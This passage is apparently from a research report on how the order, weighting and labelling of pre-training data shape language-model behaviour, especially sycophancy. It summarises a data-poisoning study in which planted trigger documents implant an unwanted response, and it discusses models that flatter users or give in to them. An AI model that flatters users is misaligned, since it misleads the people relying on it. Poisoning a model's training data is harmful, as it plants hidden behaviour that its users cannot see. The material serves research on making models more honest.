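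These edits changed the link between wording and a way of answering, which is closer to style than to disposition. The accuracy figures for the edited mixes come from base models. The researchers did examine disposition in the unedited Olmo 3 base model. When the answer began with a plain "Okay," the model gave harmful responses to 42.4% of unsafe requests, compared with 0.2% when the full stop and line breaks came before "Okay". They didn't edit training text to produce this difference, so its source is less certain.

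### Why a late edit is not a reordering

Unlike a late edit, reordering keeps the total amount of each kind of text the same. Suppose that 30% of the gendered pronouns in a corpus are feminine and that pronouns are spread evenly through the training run. The table compares four versions of the run.

| Version | Feminine share in the first 93% | Feminine share in the last 7% | Feminine share overall |
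|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Late edit | 30% | 100% | 34.9% |
| Reordering | 24.7% | 100% | 30% |
| Same number of edits, spread evenly | 34.9% | 34.9% | 34.9% |

If the late edit produces a less biased model than the original, either the extra feminine pronouns or their position could be responsible. Comparing the late edit with evenly spread edits would isolate the effect of position. Biderman and colleagues ran the original and the late edit, but not the evenly spread version. Their longer edit doesn't separate the two explanations, because it started earlier and swapped three times as much text.

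A reordered run might also end up more biased than a run with a late edit, even though the last 7% of the training data looks the same in both. To save feminine pronouns for the end, the developers have to take them from earlier text, so the model has a stronger bias toward masculine pronouns by the time it reaches the last 7%.

The "chicken" edit is further from a reordering because it created text that the corpus didn't contain. No ordering of Olmo 3's original documents would have taught the model to start reasoning after "Chicken". Similarly, if a corpus has few examples of someone politely disagreeing with a user, moving flattering forum threads to the start of training doesn't add any.

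Early placement also depends on the old text losing its effect, whereas a late edit succeeds as long as the new text has an effect. The rename mix created a strong new cue, but the old cue still worked.

### Moving passages within a training run

Biderman and colleagues also examined order without editing anything. They expected models to memorise later passages more often, because less training follows them. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. If position makes no difference, the number k of memorised passages in a batch should follow a Poisson distribution with the same average λ throughout training:

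P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

The counts for the 12-billion-parameter model fitted this distribution very well, and memorised passages weren't more common near the start or end of training. The researchers concluded that developers can't reduce memorisation by putting unwanted passages first or last.

That advice has not held up well, partly because the study never changed a passage's position in the training run. A model may memorise a sentence because it is simple or appears many times, in which case the sentence's position matters little. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by choosing passages at random and inserting them at known points.

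The researchers trained six models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The inserted material included book passages, biographies, dialogues and test questions, some appearing once and others as many as 256 times. It made up 0.08% of the tokens, and the researchers had removed matching documents from the rest of the corpus. Two models received all the insertions within one half of training, and four within one quarter.

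When the insertions came only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. Intermediate checkpoints showed that models could forget the material once it no longer appeared in the training data. A model that received the insertions only in the last quarter memorised more of them than a model that received them throughout.

The last comparison changes density as well as position, because fitting the same copies into a quarter of the run puts them closer together. But the first-quarter and last-quarter models had equally dense insertions, so the difference between them comes from timing. This is the best evidence so far that early placement alone can weaken a text's effect. Wei and colleagues recommend early placement for private and copyrighted material.

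Flattery may be harder to forget than the inserted passages, which had no close copies elsewhere. If a developer moved one forum to the start of training, later training data would still contain flattery from other sources.

The other reason is that Wei and colleagues tested models on specific text and facts. Training on test questions rarely made their models better at unseen questions from the same test, and sometimes made them worse. A sycophantic disposition would have to carry over to new conversations, so how fast a model forgets a biography may not predict how fast it loses the disposition. In addition, all these results come from base models.

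### A weak trace of order after post-training

Training on shuffled data also lets researchers isolate the effect of order. Each document's position is then random, so it shouldn't be related to anything about the document. If the finished model predicts later documents better, their position must be the cause.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, looked for such a pattern to tell whether one model was built from another. They calculated the probability that a model gave to passages from its training data, then correlated it with the passages' positions in the training order. Because some passages are easier to predict than others, they subtracted an independently trained model's score for each passage.

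Later passages had higher probabilities, but the correlation was usually between 0.001 and 0.1. Even a rank correlation of 0.1 means position accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the ranks. A count of exactly memorised passages could easily miss an effect this small, so the finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the Pythia result.

The trace also persisted. The researchers tested more than 40 models that others had made from Pythia and OLMo base models by supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation or model averaging. In all but six cases, the chance of seeing such a strong correlation in an unrelated model was about one in 100 million or less. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, they could still detect the order of the first pass through the data after another 544 billion tokens of pre-training.

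This result extends beyond base models, so post-training doesn't necessarily erase every effect of pre-training order. But the tiny probabilities come from testing huge numbers of passages, and they don't show whether a user would notice the effect. The tests measured how predictable particular text was to the model, not the facts it asserts, its style or its disposition.

Swapping one random shuffle for another doesn't seem to have large effects on general behaviour either. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 Pythia training runs, for a total of ten random seeds at each of five model sizes. Language modelling was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Most of these runs changed both the initial parameters and the data order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) separates the two and finds similar broad patterns in which kinds of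 text mattered at each stage, although order may have caused slightly more variation than the initial parameters. But a random shuffle spreads each source through the whole run, so neither study tests what happens when a source appears only at the beginning.

### When later text contradicts earlier text

A corpus can contain one reply praising a bad business plan and another explaining why the plan will fail. If the reply that comes later in training influences the model more, developers could put the sound advice last. Few researchers have tested how the order of contradictory statements in pre-training affects a model, and the closest test uses facts that change over time.

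*Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) compares 110-million-parameter models trained on such facts in chronological order with models trained on them in shuffled order. The researchers then measured how many training steps it took to update the facts again. In one type of update, the median was 44 steps for the chronological model and 89 for the shuffled one. Across four independently trained pairs, chronological order reduced the number of steps by 44–52%.

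Order clearly affected how easily a fact could be changed here, which is different from affecting which version the model prefers. If the result applied to habits, good order might have two effects that the experiment didn't test. It might make flattery easier to remove in post-training, and it might make an honest habit easier to overwrite if the post-training data contained flattery.

Models can retain a newer fact and still answer with an older one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tests four open models only on facts for which a cue about the date could bring out the newer answer. Without the cue, the models preferred the older answer at rates between 4.1% and 10.3%. The researchers didn't vary the training order, and older facts have had longer to accumulate mentions on the web, so frequency could explain the preference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the latest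 statement replaces earlier ones.

A model trained on contradictory data doesn't necessarily learn to ignore the false part. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained on both correct and false answers. When the false answers followed a single coherent rule, models of every size tested failed to filter them out. The experiments concerned factual and mathematical-style correctness in one mixed corpus, not the order of the data. But unearned praise is a fairly predictable response to someone sharing their work, so a model might learn it as a rule alongside honest criticism.

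How a fact is presented in training also affects how long a model retains it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another by training a small set of added parameters. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 2.9% of questions about the first nineteen if it had learned each from repeated statements, and 36.8% if it had learned them from varied examples. This was fine-tuning on facts with very little data, so the numbers don't transfer to pre-training. The direction of the effect is still discouraging, because web text contains flattery in many forms, which may make a model retain it longer.

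### Traces of when a model learned something

Even where later training changes a model's answers, its activations may still differ between older and newer training material. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with an invented alias, so the model couldn't rely on what it had learned in pre-training, and divided the people into six groups. They then trained the model on one group at a time, with five passes over each.

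The researchers then asked the finished model a new question about each alias and averaged its activations for each group. The six averages lay in the order of training along one direction. The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the activations whether an alias came from the first group or the last. It was right more than 90% of the time for aliases it hadn't seen, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in the size of the activations or the model's confidence didn't fully explain the probe's accuracy.

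A group's position along the direction depended mostly on when the model had last trained on it. When the researchers trained the model on an earlier group again, that group moved to the most recent end. Another 30 passes over all six groups shuffled together weakened the trace of the original order, but a probe could still distinguish the first group from the last about 63% of the time.

The stage in which a particular question appeared left a less durable trace. In another experiment, the model saw every person in both training stages, but with different questions in each. A probe was only about 60% accurate at identifying a question's stage, and this signal vanished after mixed training.

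A model might use the recency signal to handle contradictions by giving more weight to recent information, but there is no evidence that models do this without being trained to. With extra fine-tuning, a model could name which of two training stages an unfamiliar alias came from 79.8% of the time. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave testing contradictory statements in different stages for future work.

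The experiments tested facts learned in fine-tuning, and the models had no further post-training to turn them into assistants. The experiments also used a constant learning rate and no weight decay, so early updates shrank less than they would in an ordinary pre-training run. A source placed early in pre-training might have a weaker effect, or one that later training on varied text removes completely.

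## Changing how much bad text a model sees

Moving a doubtful source to the start of training works only if the model later forgets it. Lowering the source's weight is more direct, because the model sees less of the text. Developers already have automatic methods for setting source weights, though they built them to improve capability. A few researchers have varied the amount of toxic or junk text and measured how the finished model behaved. Their results seem to conflict, and none of these experiments used sycophantic text or measured sycophancy.

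### DoReMi, step by step

Developers used to set source weights by intuition, or by training many models on different mixes and comparing their benchmark scores. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) instead used two small models to calculate weights for the 22 sources in The Pile.

DoReMi first trained a reference model with 280 million parameters on The Pile's default mix. It then trained a proxy model of the same size while adjusting the weight of each source. It averaged those weights over the proxy run and used the averages to sample training text for a model with 8 billion parameters.

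The middle step starts with equal weights, and every batch samples the sources equally. For each source i, the software compares the two models' losses token by token and computes the excess loss:

λ_i = average over the source's tokens of max(ℓ_proxy − ℓ_ref, 0)

A high value means that the reference model has learned to predict the text and the proxy hasn't yet. The source's weight α_i then changes to

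α_i · exp(ηλ_i) / Σ_j α_j · exp(ηλ_j)

where the step size η is 1. The software mixes in 0.1% of the equal weights so that no source drops to zero. It then updates the proxy with each source's loss multiplied by its new weight.

Suppose three sources start with a third of the weight each and have excess losses of 0.3, 0.1 and 0. After one step, their weights are 39%, 32% and 29%. If the excess losses stayed the same for ten steps, the weights would be 84%, 11% and 4%. In practice, the proxy learns most from the source with the highest weight, so that source's excess loss falls and its weight stops growing.

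The 8-billion-parameter model scored 6.5 points higher on average across five tasks than a model trained on the default mix. It also reached that model's final accuracy in 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation needed to train the large one.

### Which sources lose weight

| Source in The Pile | Default weight | DoReMi weight |
|---|---|---|
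| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Hacker News | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Medical papers (PubMed Central) | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| Scientific preprints | 10.5% | 0.4% |

DoReMi reduced the weight of scientific preprints by a factor of 29, although they are not generally considered harmful. A source loses weight when the proxy model can improve little on it relative to the reference model. This happens when both models predict the text easily, and also when neither can predict it well. Flattering forum replies could therefore lose weight if they consist of stock phrases that both models soon predict well, or gain weight if they take longer to learn.

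The weights also depend on the proxy model. When Xie and colleagues used a proxy with a billion parameters, a different collection of web text gained the most weight. A source's weight is therefore an unreliable measure even of its usefulness.

The researchers repeated the procedure three times on a second corpus, assembled for Google's GLaM model, each time using the previous weights for the reference model. Forums ended with 4% of the weight and conversations with 22%. Tuning the weights on benchmark tasks gave similar results, 2% and 27%. If the conversations contained more flattery than the forums, both methods gave the more flattering source a larger share.

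The large model predicted every source in The Pile better than the baseline did, including the sources that had lost weight. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very random text needs few examples, and that what the model learns from other sources carries over. This is the most awkward result for demotion because, by the same logic, a developer could cut a forum's weight sharply and still get a model that predicts forum posts well, including the flattery in them.

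### Newer ways to choose a mix

The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) defines the best data mix as the one that produces the best model performance, which researchers commonly measure as loss on held-out text. Finding that mix exactly is usually impractical because each candidate mix leads to a different trained model. Most methods therefore simplify the goal, how they model training, or both.

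Recent work has tried to make the weight estimates steadier and the groups of text more useful. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) shows that DoReMi-style weights can vary widely when the proxy model makes only one pass through the data, so a stable average may require a large part of the corpus. Its method instead searches for weights that suit a chosen validation set. *DomainPilot* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, describes a method that clusters documents and then searches for the best proportions. The method is called CLIMB but is unrelated to the BabyLM study of that name. Clustering might separate a forum's explanations from its flattery, but the search would still weight each cluster by its effect on performance.

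*DomainPilot* also points out that text can have a high loss because it is new to the model, noisy, difficult, or so short that the measurement is unstable. None of these causes indicates whether an answer agrees with a user too readily.

*Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) is a partial exception. Its method sets fixed weights that move a base model towards a particular target model, as measured by the log probabilities the two models assign to text. The target could in principle be a model that flatters less, but two models that assign similar probabilities to documents can still respond differently when a user objects.

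The other methods choose weights to improve loss or benchmark scores, so they lower a source's weight only when it doesn't help with those. A forum that contains both Python help and flattery would keep its weight if the Python help was useful enough. To lower its weight because of the flattery, developers would need to know how the amount of such text affects a model's behaviour. Experiments on other kinds of bad text give some idea of this.

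### Toxic text in pre-training

Developers often filter abusive text out of the corpus because they expect a model trained on it to produce more abuse. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leaving some of it in might help after later correction.

Researchers trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models from scratch on C4 (a cleaned web corpus) and posts from 4chan (an anonymous forum known for abuse). They kept the amount of C4 constant and added enough 4chan posts to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data, so the total training text rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models for each percentage.

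Their reasoning starts from how models store concepts. A network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

where v_i is the feature's direction, with length one. A value of 0 means that the direction is at a right angle to all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. If toxicity is entangled with an ordinary concept, suppressing it will damage the ordinary concept too.

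In a toy network with four dimensions and 12 features, the average entanglement couldn't be lower than 0.43. Features from an under-represented source were more entangled than the rest, but became less entangled as the researchers added examples of them. Li and colleagues expected that adding toxic text would likewise make toxicity less entangled in a language model.

They tested this with linear probes on the activations of each attention head, a small component that moves information between tokens. The probes classified 8,960 texts, split into training and validation sets, as toxic or harmless. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% toxic text than in the model trained on C4 alone. The toxic-trained model also had more heads with especially accurate probes, which is more useful because steering needs only a few good heads.

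The researchers then tried to reduce the models' toxicity by prompting them to be respectful, steering the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity, or training them further with SFT or DPO. Another program rated the toxicity of the models' responses to two sets of prompts. ToxiGen contains statements about minority groups and other people, and *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) contains unfinished sentences that tend to draw out toxic completions. The table compares the models trained without toxic text and with 10% toxic text. It shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 and loss on ordinary web text.

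| Correction | ToxiGen: 0% toxic text | ToxiGen: 10% | RealToxicityPrompts: 0% | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% | Loss: 0% | Loss: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
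| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without correction, the toxic text made the model more toxic. After every correction, the model that had seen toxic text was less toxic than the one that had not, though the difference was small with SFT. The DPO row is the most relevant to developers, who already use DPO widely, and here it lowered toxicity much further at almost the same loss.

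The steering results are harder to compare because the same setting damaged the toxic-trained model more. Strong steering multiplied its perplexity by about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for the clean model. At a similar loss, medium steering of the toxic-trained model beat strong steering of the clean model on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but did slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The weak steering results support the researchers' claim more strongly, since weak steering did little damage to either model.

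Adding more toxic text reduced toxicity only up to a point. With steering, toxicity was lowest at a dose of 10% and then rose, although it stayed below that of the clean model. With DPO, ToxiGen scores were similar at 10% and 15% and rose at 20%. Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the best dose by experiment, and these models were too small to determine it for larger ones.

The toxic-trained models also had more training text than the clean model, and 4chan differs from C4 in more than its abuse. Its slang, arguments or short replies might help a model recognise toxic language. Adding the same amount of text from a more polite forum would have tested this. The experiment shows that adding some toxic text to the clean text can help, but not whether replacing clean text with toxic text would help when the total amount is fixed.

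Removing all the bad text doesn't guarantee a safe model. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal et al., 2026) found that, under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of those tested, although the others were also trained on extra safety material.

### Junk posts in continued training

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) seem to show in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* that bad text does lasting harm. They trained four post-trained models further on Twitter/X posts, then on 5,000 general instruction examples to restore the models' ability to follow requests.

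The study used two definitions of junk. Under the engagement definition, a junk post had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while a control post had more than 100 tokens and none of these reactions. Under the quality definition, GPT-4o-mini labelled posts as junk if they contained clickbait, exaggerated claims, conspiracy theories or superficial lifestyle content. Its labels agreed with human judgments 76% of the time. Each dataset had about 1.22 million tokens, and the models went through it three times.

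The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct under the engagement definition. The researchers measured accuracy on school science questions when the model reasoned step by step, performance at finding information in a long text, and compliance with harmful requests.

| Junk share | Science questions | Long-text tasks | Risk score on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training on posts | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
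| 0% (control posts only) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

The harm was far from proportional to the share of junk. At 20% junk, the model performed almost as well as it did with none, and most of the increase in risk came between 20% and 50%. Under the quality definition, replacing a fifth of the junk with better posts brought the science score back to the control level. In this setting, reducing the junk without removing it all would have prevented most of the harm.

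Llama 3 8B was also the most sensitive of the four models. Going from no junk to all junk lowered the science score from 88.0 to 83.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 90.3 to 86.4 for Qwen3 4B. In a separate test, Llama 3 70B dropped about five points on the harder science questions, but that test compared the junk-trained model only with the original.

The choice of control affects how harmful the junk looks. Training on the same number of tokens from C4 instead of posts gave a science score of 66.6, 5.5 points below the score with long, unpopular posts. Continued training therefore caused some damage. A random sample of posts gave a similar science score (66.8) but a much lower score than C4 on long texts (76.4 against 90.3).

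Selecting posts by popularity alone lowered the science score by 16.6 points compared with a matching control, while selecting by length alone lowered it by 10.0. Popular posts evidently did harm through something besides their brevity, but the experiment doesn't identify what. Length mattered more for the long-text tasks and for harmful requests. Short posts may have taught the model to give short answers, which would fit the finding that most of its reasoning errors came from skipping the reasoning altogether.

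The study's closest measure of sycophancy was agreeableness, scored with a personality test. When junk was defined by engagement, agreeableness was lower with all junk (64.3) than with none (75.3). When junk was defined by quality, it was higher with all junk (82.0) than with none (70.6). An agreeable answer to a question about social situations isn't necessarily sycophantic, but the result is a reason not to assume that demoting "junk" would reduce flattery.

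The damage also depended heavily on the learning rate. At a tenth of the usual rate, the gap in long-text scores between training on all junk and training on none shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. At ten times the usual rate, the score fell to 40.3 even when the model was trained on the control posts.

### How much of the damage later training repaired

Xing and colleagues tried to repair the model trained entirely on text classed as junk by its engagement. They increased the instruction data from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, and the larger set had 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. Separately, they trained the model on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 before the instruction stage.

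Instruction data helped more than clean web text, but neither restored the original model's performance. The best repaired models were still 17.3 points behind on the science questions (compared with 20.0 in the table above), 9 points behind on long texts (compared with 22.9) and 17.4 points worse on harmful requests (compared with 27.4). The model seems to have recovered most on long texts and little on reasoning.

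Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage is deeply internalised, which goes further than their evidence. They used at most 2.4 million tokens of clean web text, less than a single batch in Olmo 3's pre-training. Llama 3's own post-training was also far more extensive than their 50,000 general examples. The experiment shows that small repairs weren't enough, but it doesn't show whether a full round of post-training would have been.

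Selecting good text before training may be easier than repairing the model afterwards. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) tested a selection method on a similar pool of 50,000 samples, 90% of them junk. Of the 5,000 samples the method chose for training, 87.6% came from the good 10%. However, the junk in this pool was full of fragments and links, and a fluent, flattering reply would be harder to detect.

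### Why one model recovered and the other didn't

| | Li and colleagues | Xing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A new model | A post-trained assistant |
| Bad text | 4chan posts | Popular, short posts, or sensational ones |
| Highest dose | About 5.6 billion tokens | 1.22 million tokens, three times |
| Clean text trained alongside the highest dose | 20.1 billion tokens | None |
| Main measures | Toxicity | Reasoning, long texts and harmful requests |
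| Correction | Aimed mostly at toxicity | General instructions or web text |

Before any correction, the two studies agree. More toxic text made Li and colleagues' base models more toxic, and more junk made Xing and colleagues' models more willing to help with harmful requests. The earlier *RealToxicityPrompts* paper reports a similar result from continuing GPT-2's pre-training on either toxic or non-toxic web text, with no correction afterwards. Over 25 unprompted attempts, the version trained on toxic text had a 93% chance of producing toxic text at least once, compared with 9% for the version trained on non-toxic text. So measuring toxicity doesn't, on its own, make bad text look harmless.

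The type of correction probably explains much of the difference. Li and colleagues steered directly against toxicity, using examples people had labelled as toxic, while Xing and colleagues deliberately chose general data that wasn't tailored to their tests. But when Xing and colleagues gave the damaged model GPT-4o-mini's criticisms of its reasoning, after six rounds it skipped steps about as rarely as the original model. The model couldn't achieve this with its own criticisms, though, and an outside model that points out errors also supplies some of the reasoning.

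The kind of harm also matters. A clearer internal representation of toxicity makes it easier for a correction to target and suppress. A clearer representation of clickbait wouldn't obviously help repair reasoning, because training then has to restore an ability or a habit of using it.

The junk also came at the very end of training, while the 4chan posts were mixed with clean text in a long pre-training run. In the experiments on inserted passages, late text left a stronger trace, so some of the damage attributed to junk may be due to its position. Xing and colleagues say they didn't try to simulate pre-training from scratch, where other text might dilute the junk. Training a new model with the same junk spread through the corpus would show how much position matters.

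Sycophancy resembles toxicity more than lost reasoning, because developers want to suppress a behaviour the model can already produce. Even so, keeping extra flattering text in the corpus might add little, because Olmo 3 already had a usable direction for sycophancy after about 13 billion tokens of ordinary pre-training. Corrections for sycophancy are also less dependable. DPO made the toxic-trained models much less toxic, but Olmo 3's DPO stage more than doubled its capitulation in one test. If a developer keeps flattering text and relies on preference training to correct it, both stages could make the model more sycophantic.

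### Count against proportion

All these experiments report bad text as a share of the training data, but for some behaviours the number of documents matters more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the corpus so that the model learns an unwanted response to a particular trigger. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of text suited to its size.

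Roughly the same number of planted documents was enough for the attack to work on every model, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the documents made up a far smaller share of its corpus. This could be partly because larger models learn from fewer examples. But in fine-tuning experiments on a single model, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean data a hundredfold.

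A simple counting model suggests why. Suppose that a certain context appears in the training data n times with the unwanted response and m times with some other response. A model that matched these frequencies would give the unwanted response with probability

n / (n + m)

Clean text lowers this probability only if it raises m, and it can raise m only if it contains the same context. If an attacker chooses a trigger that appears nowhere else, m is zero however large the corpus is. Real models need more than one example to learn the connection, but unrelated text gives them no competing examples.

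Developers can lower a source's share of the training data by sampling it less often or by adding other data, but only the first reduces the number of bad examples the model sees. In the hypothetical one-trillion-token run, the forum has 500 million posts. If one in a million is an example of some narrow habit, the forum contains 500 examples. Sampling the forum a fifth as often leaves about 100, which may or may not be too few to teach the habit. Keeping the whole forum and adding textbooks leaves all 500. If 50 examples are enough to teach the habit, neither method will prevent it.

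Changing the amount of bad text should affect flattery differently, because the situations in which people flatter are common. People share their plans and drafts all over the web and get both kind and critical replies. The figures below are invented and assume a corpus with a million replies to people who shared a bad business plan, half of them on the forum.

| Change to the corpus | Replies that praise the plan | Replies that criticise it | Share that praise it |
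|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 400,000 | 60% |
| Sample the forum a fifth as often | 280,000 | 320,000 | 47% |
| Add 50 billion tokens of textbooks | 600,000 | 400,000 | 60% |
| Add 500,000 critical replies | 600,000 | 900,000 | 40% |

In the first row, the forum supplies 400,000 of the replies that praise the plan and 100,000 of those that criticise it. Sampling the forum less lowers the share of replies that praise the plan because the other sources are more critical. If they were as flattering as the forum, the share would stay at 80%. Adding critical replies lowers the share in either case.

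This counting model is a large simplification, because language models generalise between contexts. For example, a textbook that corrects common mistakes might make a language model slightly more willing to correct a user. The counting model also hasn't been tested for sycophancy. Xing and colleagues changed the number and share of junk posts together, and Li and colleagues did the same with toxic posts, so we can't separate the effects of number and share in either study. Souly and colleagues tested only narrow behaviours with a trigger and didn't examine whether these survive realistic post-training. They also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened one of the behaviours, which a pure counting model wouldn't predict.

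Sycophancy may take more examples to learn than a triggered behaviour, since Blank and colleagues saw the full effect only with about 75,000 preference pairs. Their result comes from preference training rather than pre-training, but a trait that depends on many weak examples should be easier to reduce by demoting those examples than a trait that depends on a few strong ones.

Capitulation in conversation may be harder to reduce than flattery of business plans, because relatively few web pages show an assistant replying to a user who objects to a correct answer. If most such exchanges come from instruction data added late in training, giving forums less weight would have little effect on capitulation.

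## Labelling bad text instead of demoting it

Sampling a forum less often reduces the model's exposure to its good explanations as well as its flattery. Labelling keeps every post but marks the ones the model shouldn't imitate, and developers then prompt the trained model for text of the unmarked kind. Li and colleagues also kept toxic posts in the corpus, but they didn't label them and instead corrected the model later. The experiments below labelled abuse, personal information, code style, invented facts and the sources of web pages, but none labelled sycophancy.

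### Conditional training

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, wanted models to learn from undesirable text without reproducing it. Their method, conditional training, splits each document into sentences, or into lines for code, and a program scores each segment. The researchers put a good tag before the segments that pass a cut-off and a bad tag before the rest, then train on tags and text with the usual next-token loss. To generate text with the finished model, they start it with the good tag and set the bad tag's probability to zero.

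They tried this on three kinds of unwanted text. A classifier estimated how likely each sentence was to be toxic, a second program searched for personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and a third checked Python code against PEP8, a style guide. A sentence got the good tag only if its toxicity probability was at most 0.00056, and a single personal detail or style violation was enough for a bad tag.

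The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, both very small by current standards. The researchers left a random 1% of segments untagged because this slightly improved capability.

### One flattering sentence and one frank one

Suppose someone posts a plan for a café and gets this reply, which a grader has tagged sentence by sentence:

| Tag | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Bad | This is a brilliant plan, and a café by the station can't fail. |
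| Good | The rent would take half of what you expect to sell. |

Training on the first sentence makes its words more likely after a business plan and a bad tag. The model still learns the grammar, the connection between stations and cafés, and what flattery sounds like. Training on the second sentence makes frank criticism more likely after a good tag. Filtering out the first sentence would have removed its ordinary content too, and lowering its weight would have weakened the flattery and the ordinary content equally.

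The same parameters produce the predictions after both tags, so learning to predict praise after the bad tag may also make praise slightly more probable after the good tag. Training on enough good-tagged replies reverses that increase.

The model also learns to predict the tags, because the loss includes them. If most replies to business plans flatter the writer, a bad tag becomes the most likely text to follow a post containing a business plan. A model that could generate its own tags would often produce the bad one and then a flattering reply, so the researchers had to block that tag.

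### Labels against filtering and loss weighting

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with ordinary pre-training and several alternatives. The table shows the main ones.

| Method | Treatment of bad text | Undesirable output | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Labels each bad segment | Lowest for toxicity and personal information | Close to ordinary training, except on programming problems |
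| Filtering | Drops documents with a poor average score | Lowest for code style, second lowest for the other two | Largest loss of any method for personal information and code style |
| Unlikelihood | Lowers the probability of bad segments | Much lower for toxicity, slightly lower for the other two | Very low accuracy on LAMBADA in the toxicity experiment |
| Reward weighting | Gives bad segments less weight in the loss | Slightly lower | Significant loss |

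The average toxicity of 4,096 samples was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the conditional one, about a thirteenth as much. Conditional training was slightly more accurate than ordinary training on LAMBADA. On programming problems it did worse, and filtering and reward weighting did at least as well.

The same classifiers were used to tag the training text and grade the output. A model can therefore score well by avoiding whatever the classifier detects, including harmless words wrongly flagged as abuse, while still producing abuse that the classifier doesn't detect.

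Reward weighting is a form of demotion, so its poor result looks like evidence against demoting text through the loss. But the weights were mild. The method multiplies each segment's loss by

exp(R/β)

where R is the segment's score and β controls how much the score matters. In the toxicity experiment, R was minus the probability of toxicity and β was 1, so even a sentence that was certain to be toxic kept e⁻¹, or 37%, of the weight of a harmless one. For personal information, R was minus the number of details per character and β was 10. By that formula, a 50-character sentence containing one phone number kept 99.8% of its weight. An experiment that barely demotes the bad text can't show that stronger demotion would fail.

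The researchers also tested whether labelling could start partway through training. They took models trained without tags on 50% or 90% of the data and trained them on the rest with tags. The score for personal information was 0.0018 with tags in the second half and 0.0023 with tags in the last tenth, compared with 0.0013 for tags throughout. All three models saw the same text in the same order, but the late-tagged models saw fewer tags, so the difference could come from the amount of labelling, its timing, or both. Introducing the tags also caused a setback that lasted about 100 million tokens, a large part of the shorter run.

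Labels made it harder to draw bad text out of models, but did not make the models safe. Another language model wrote prompts designed to do this over ten rounds. In the toxicity experiment, the most effective prompt against the ordinary model gave responses with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model. Average scores were still rising after the tenth round.

How well this works in larger models is less clear. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *pretraining language models with human preferences* asked whether results would change with billions of parameters, and the reply began "We're not sure." Korbak and colleagues do note that Google's PaLM 2 had good results on toxicity with only a fraction of its pre-training data tagged.

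### Tags that change what a model believes

In conditional training, the tag affects what the model generates. A tag could also act during training, by changing how much the model learns from a document, and then nobody would have to supply it at deployment. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found such an effect when fine-tuning models on invented facts.

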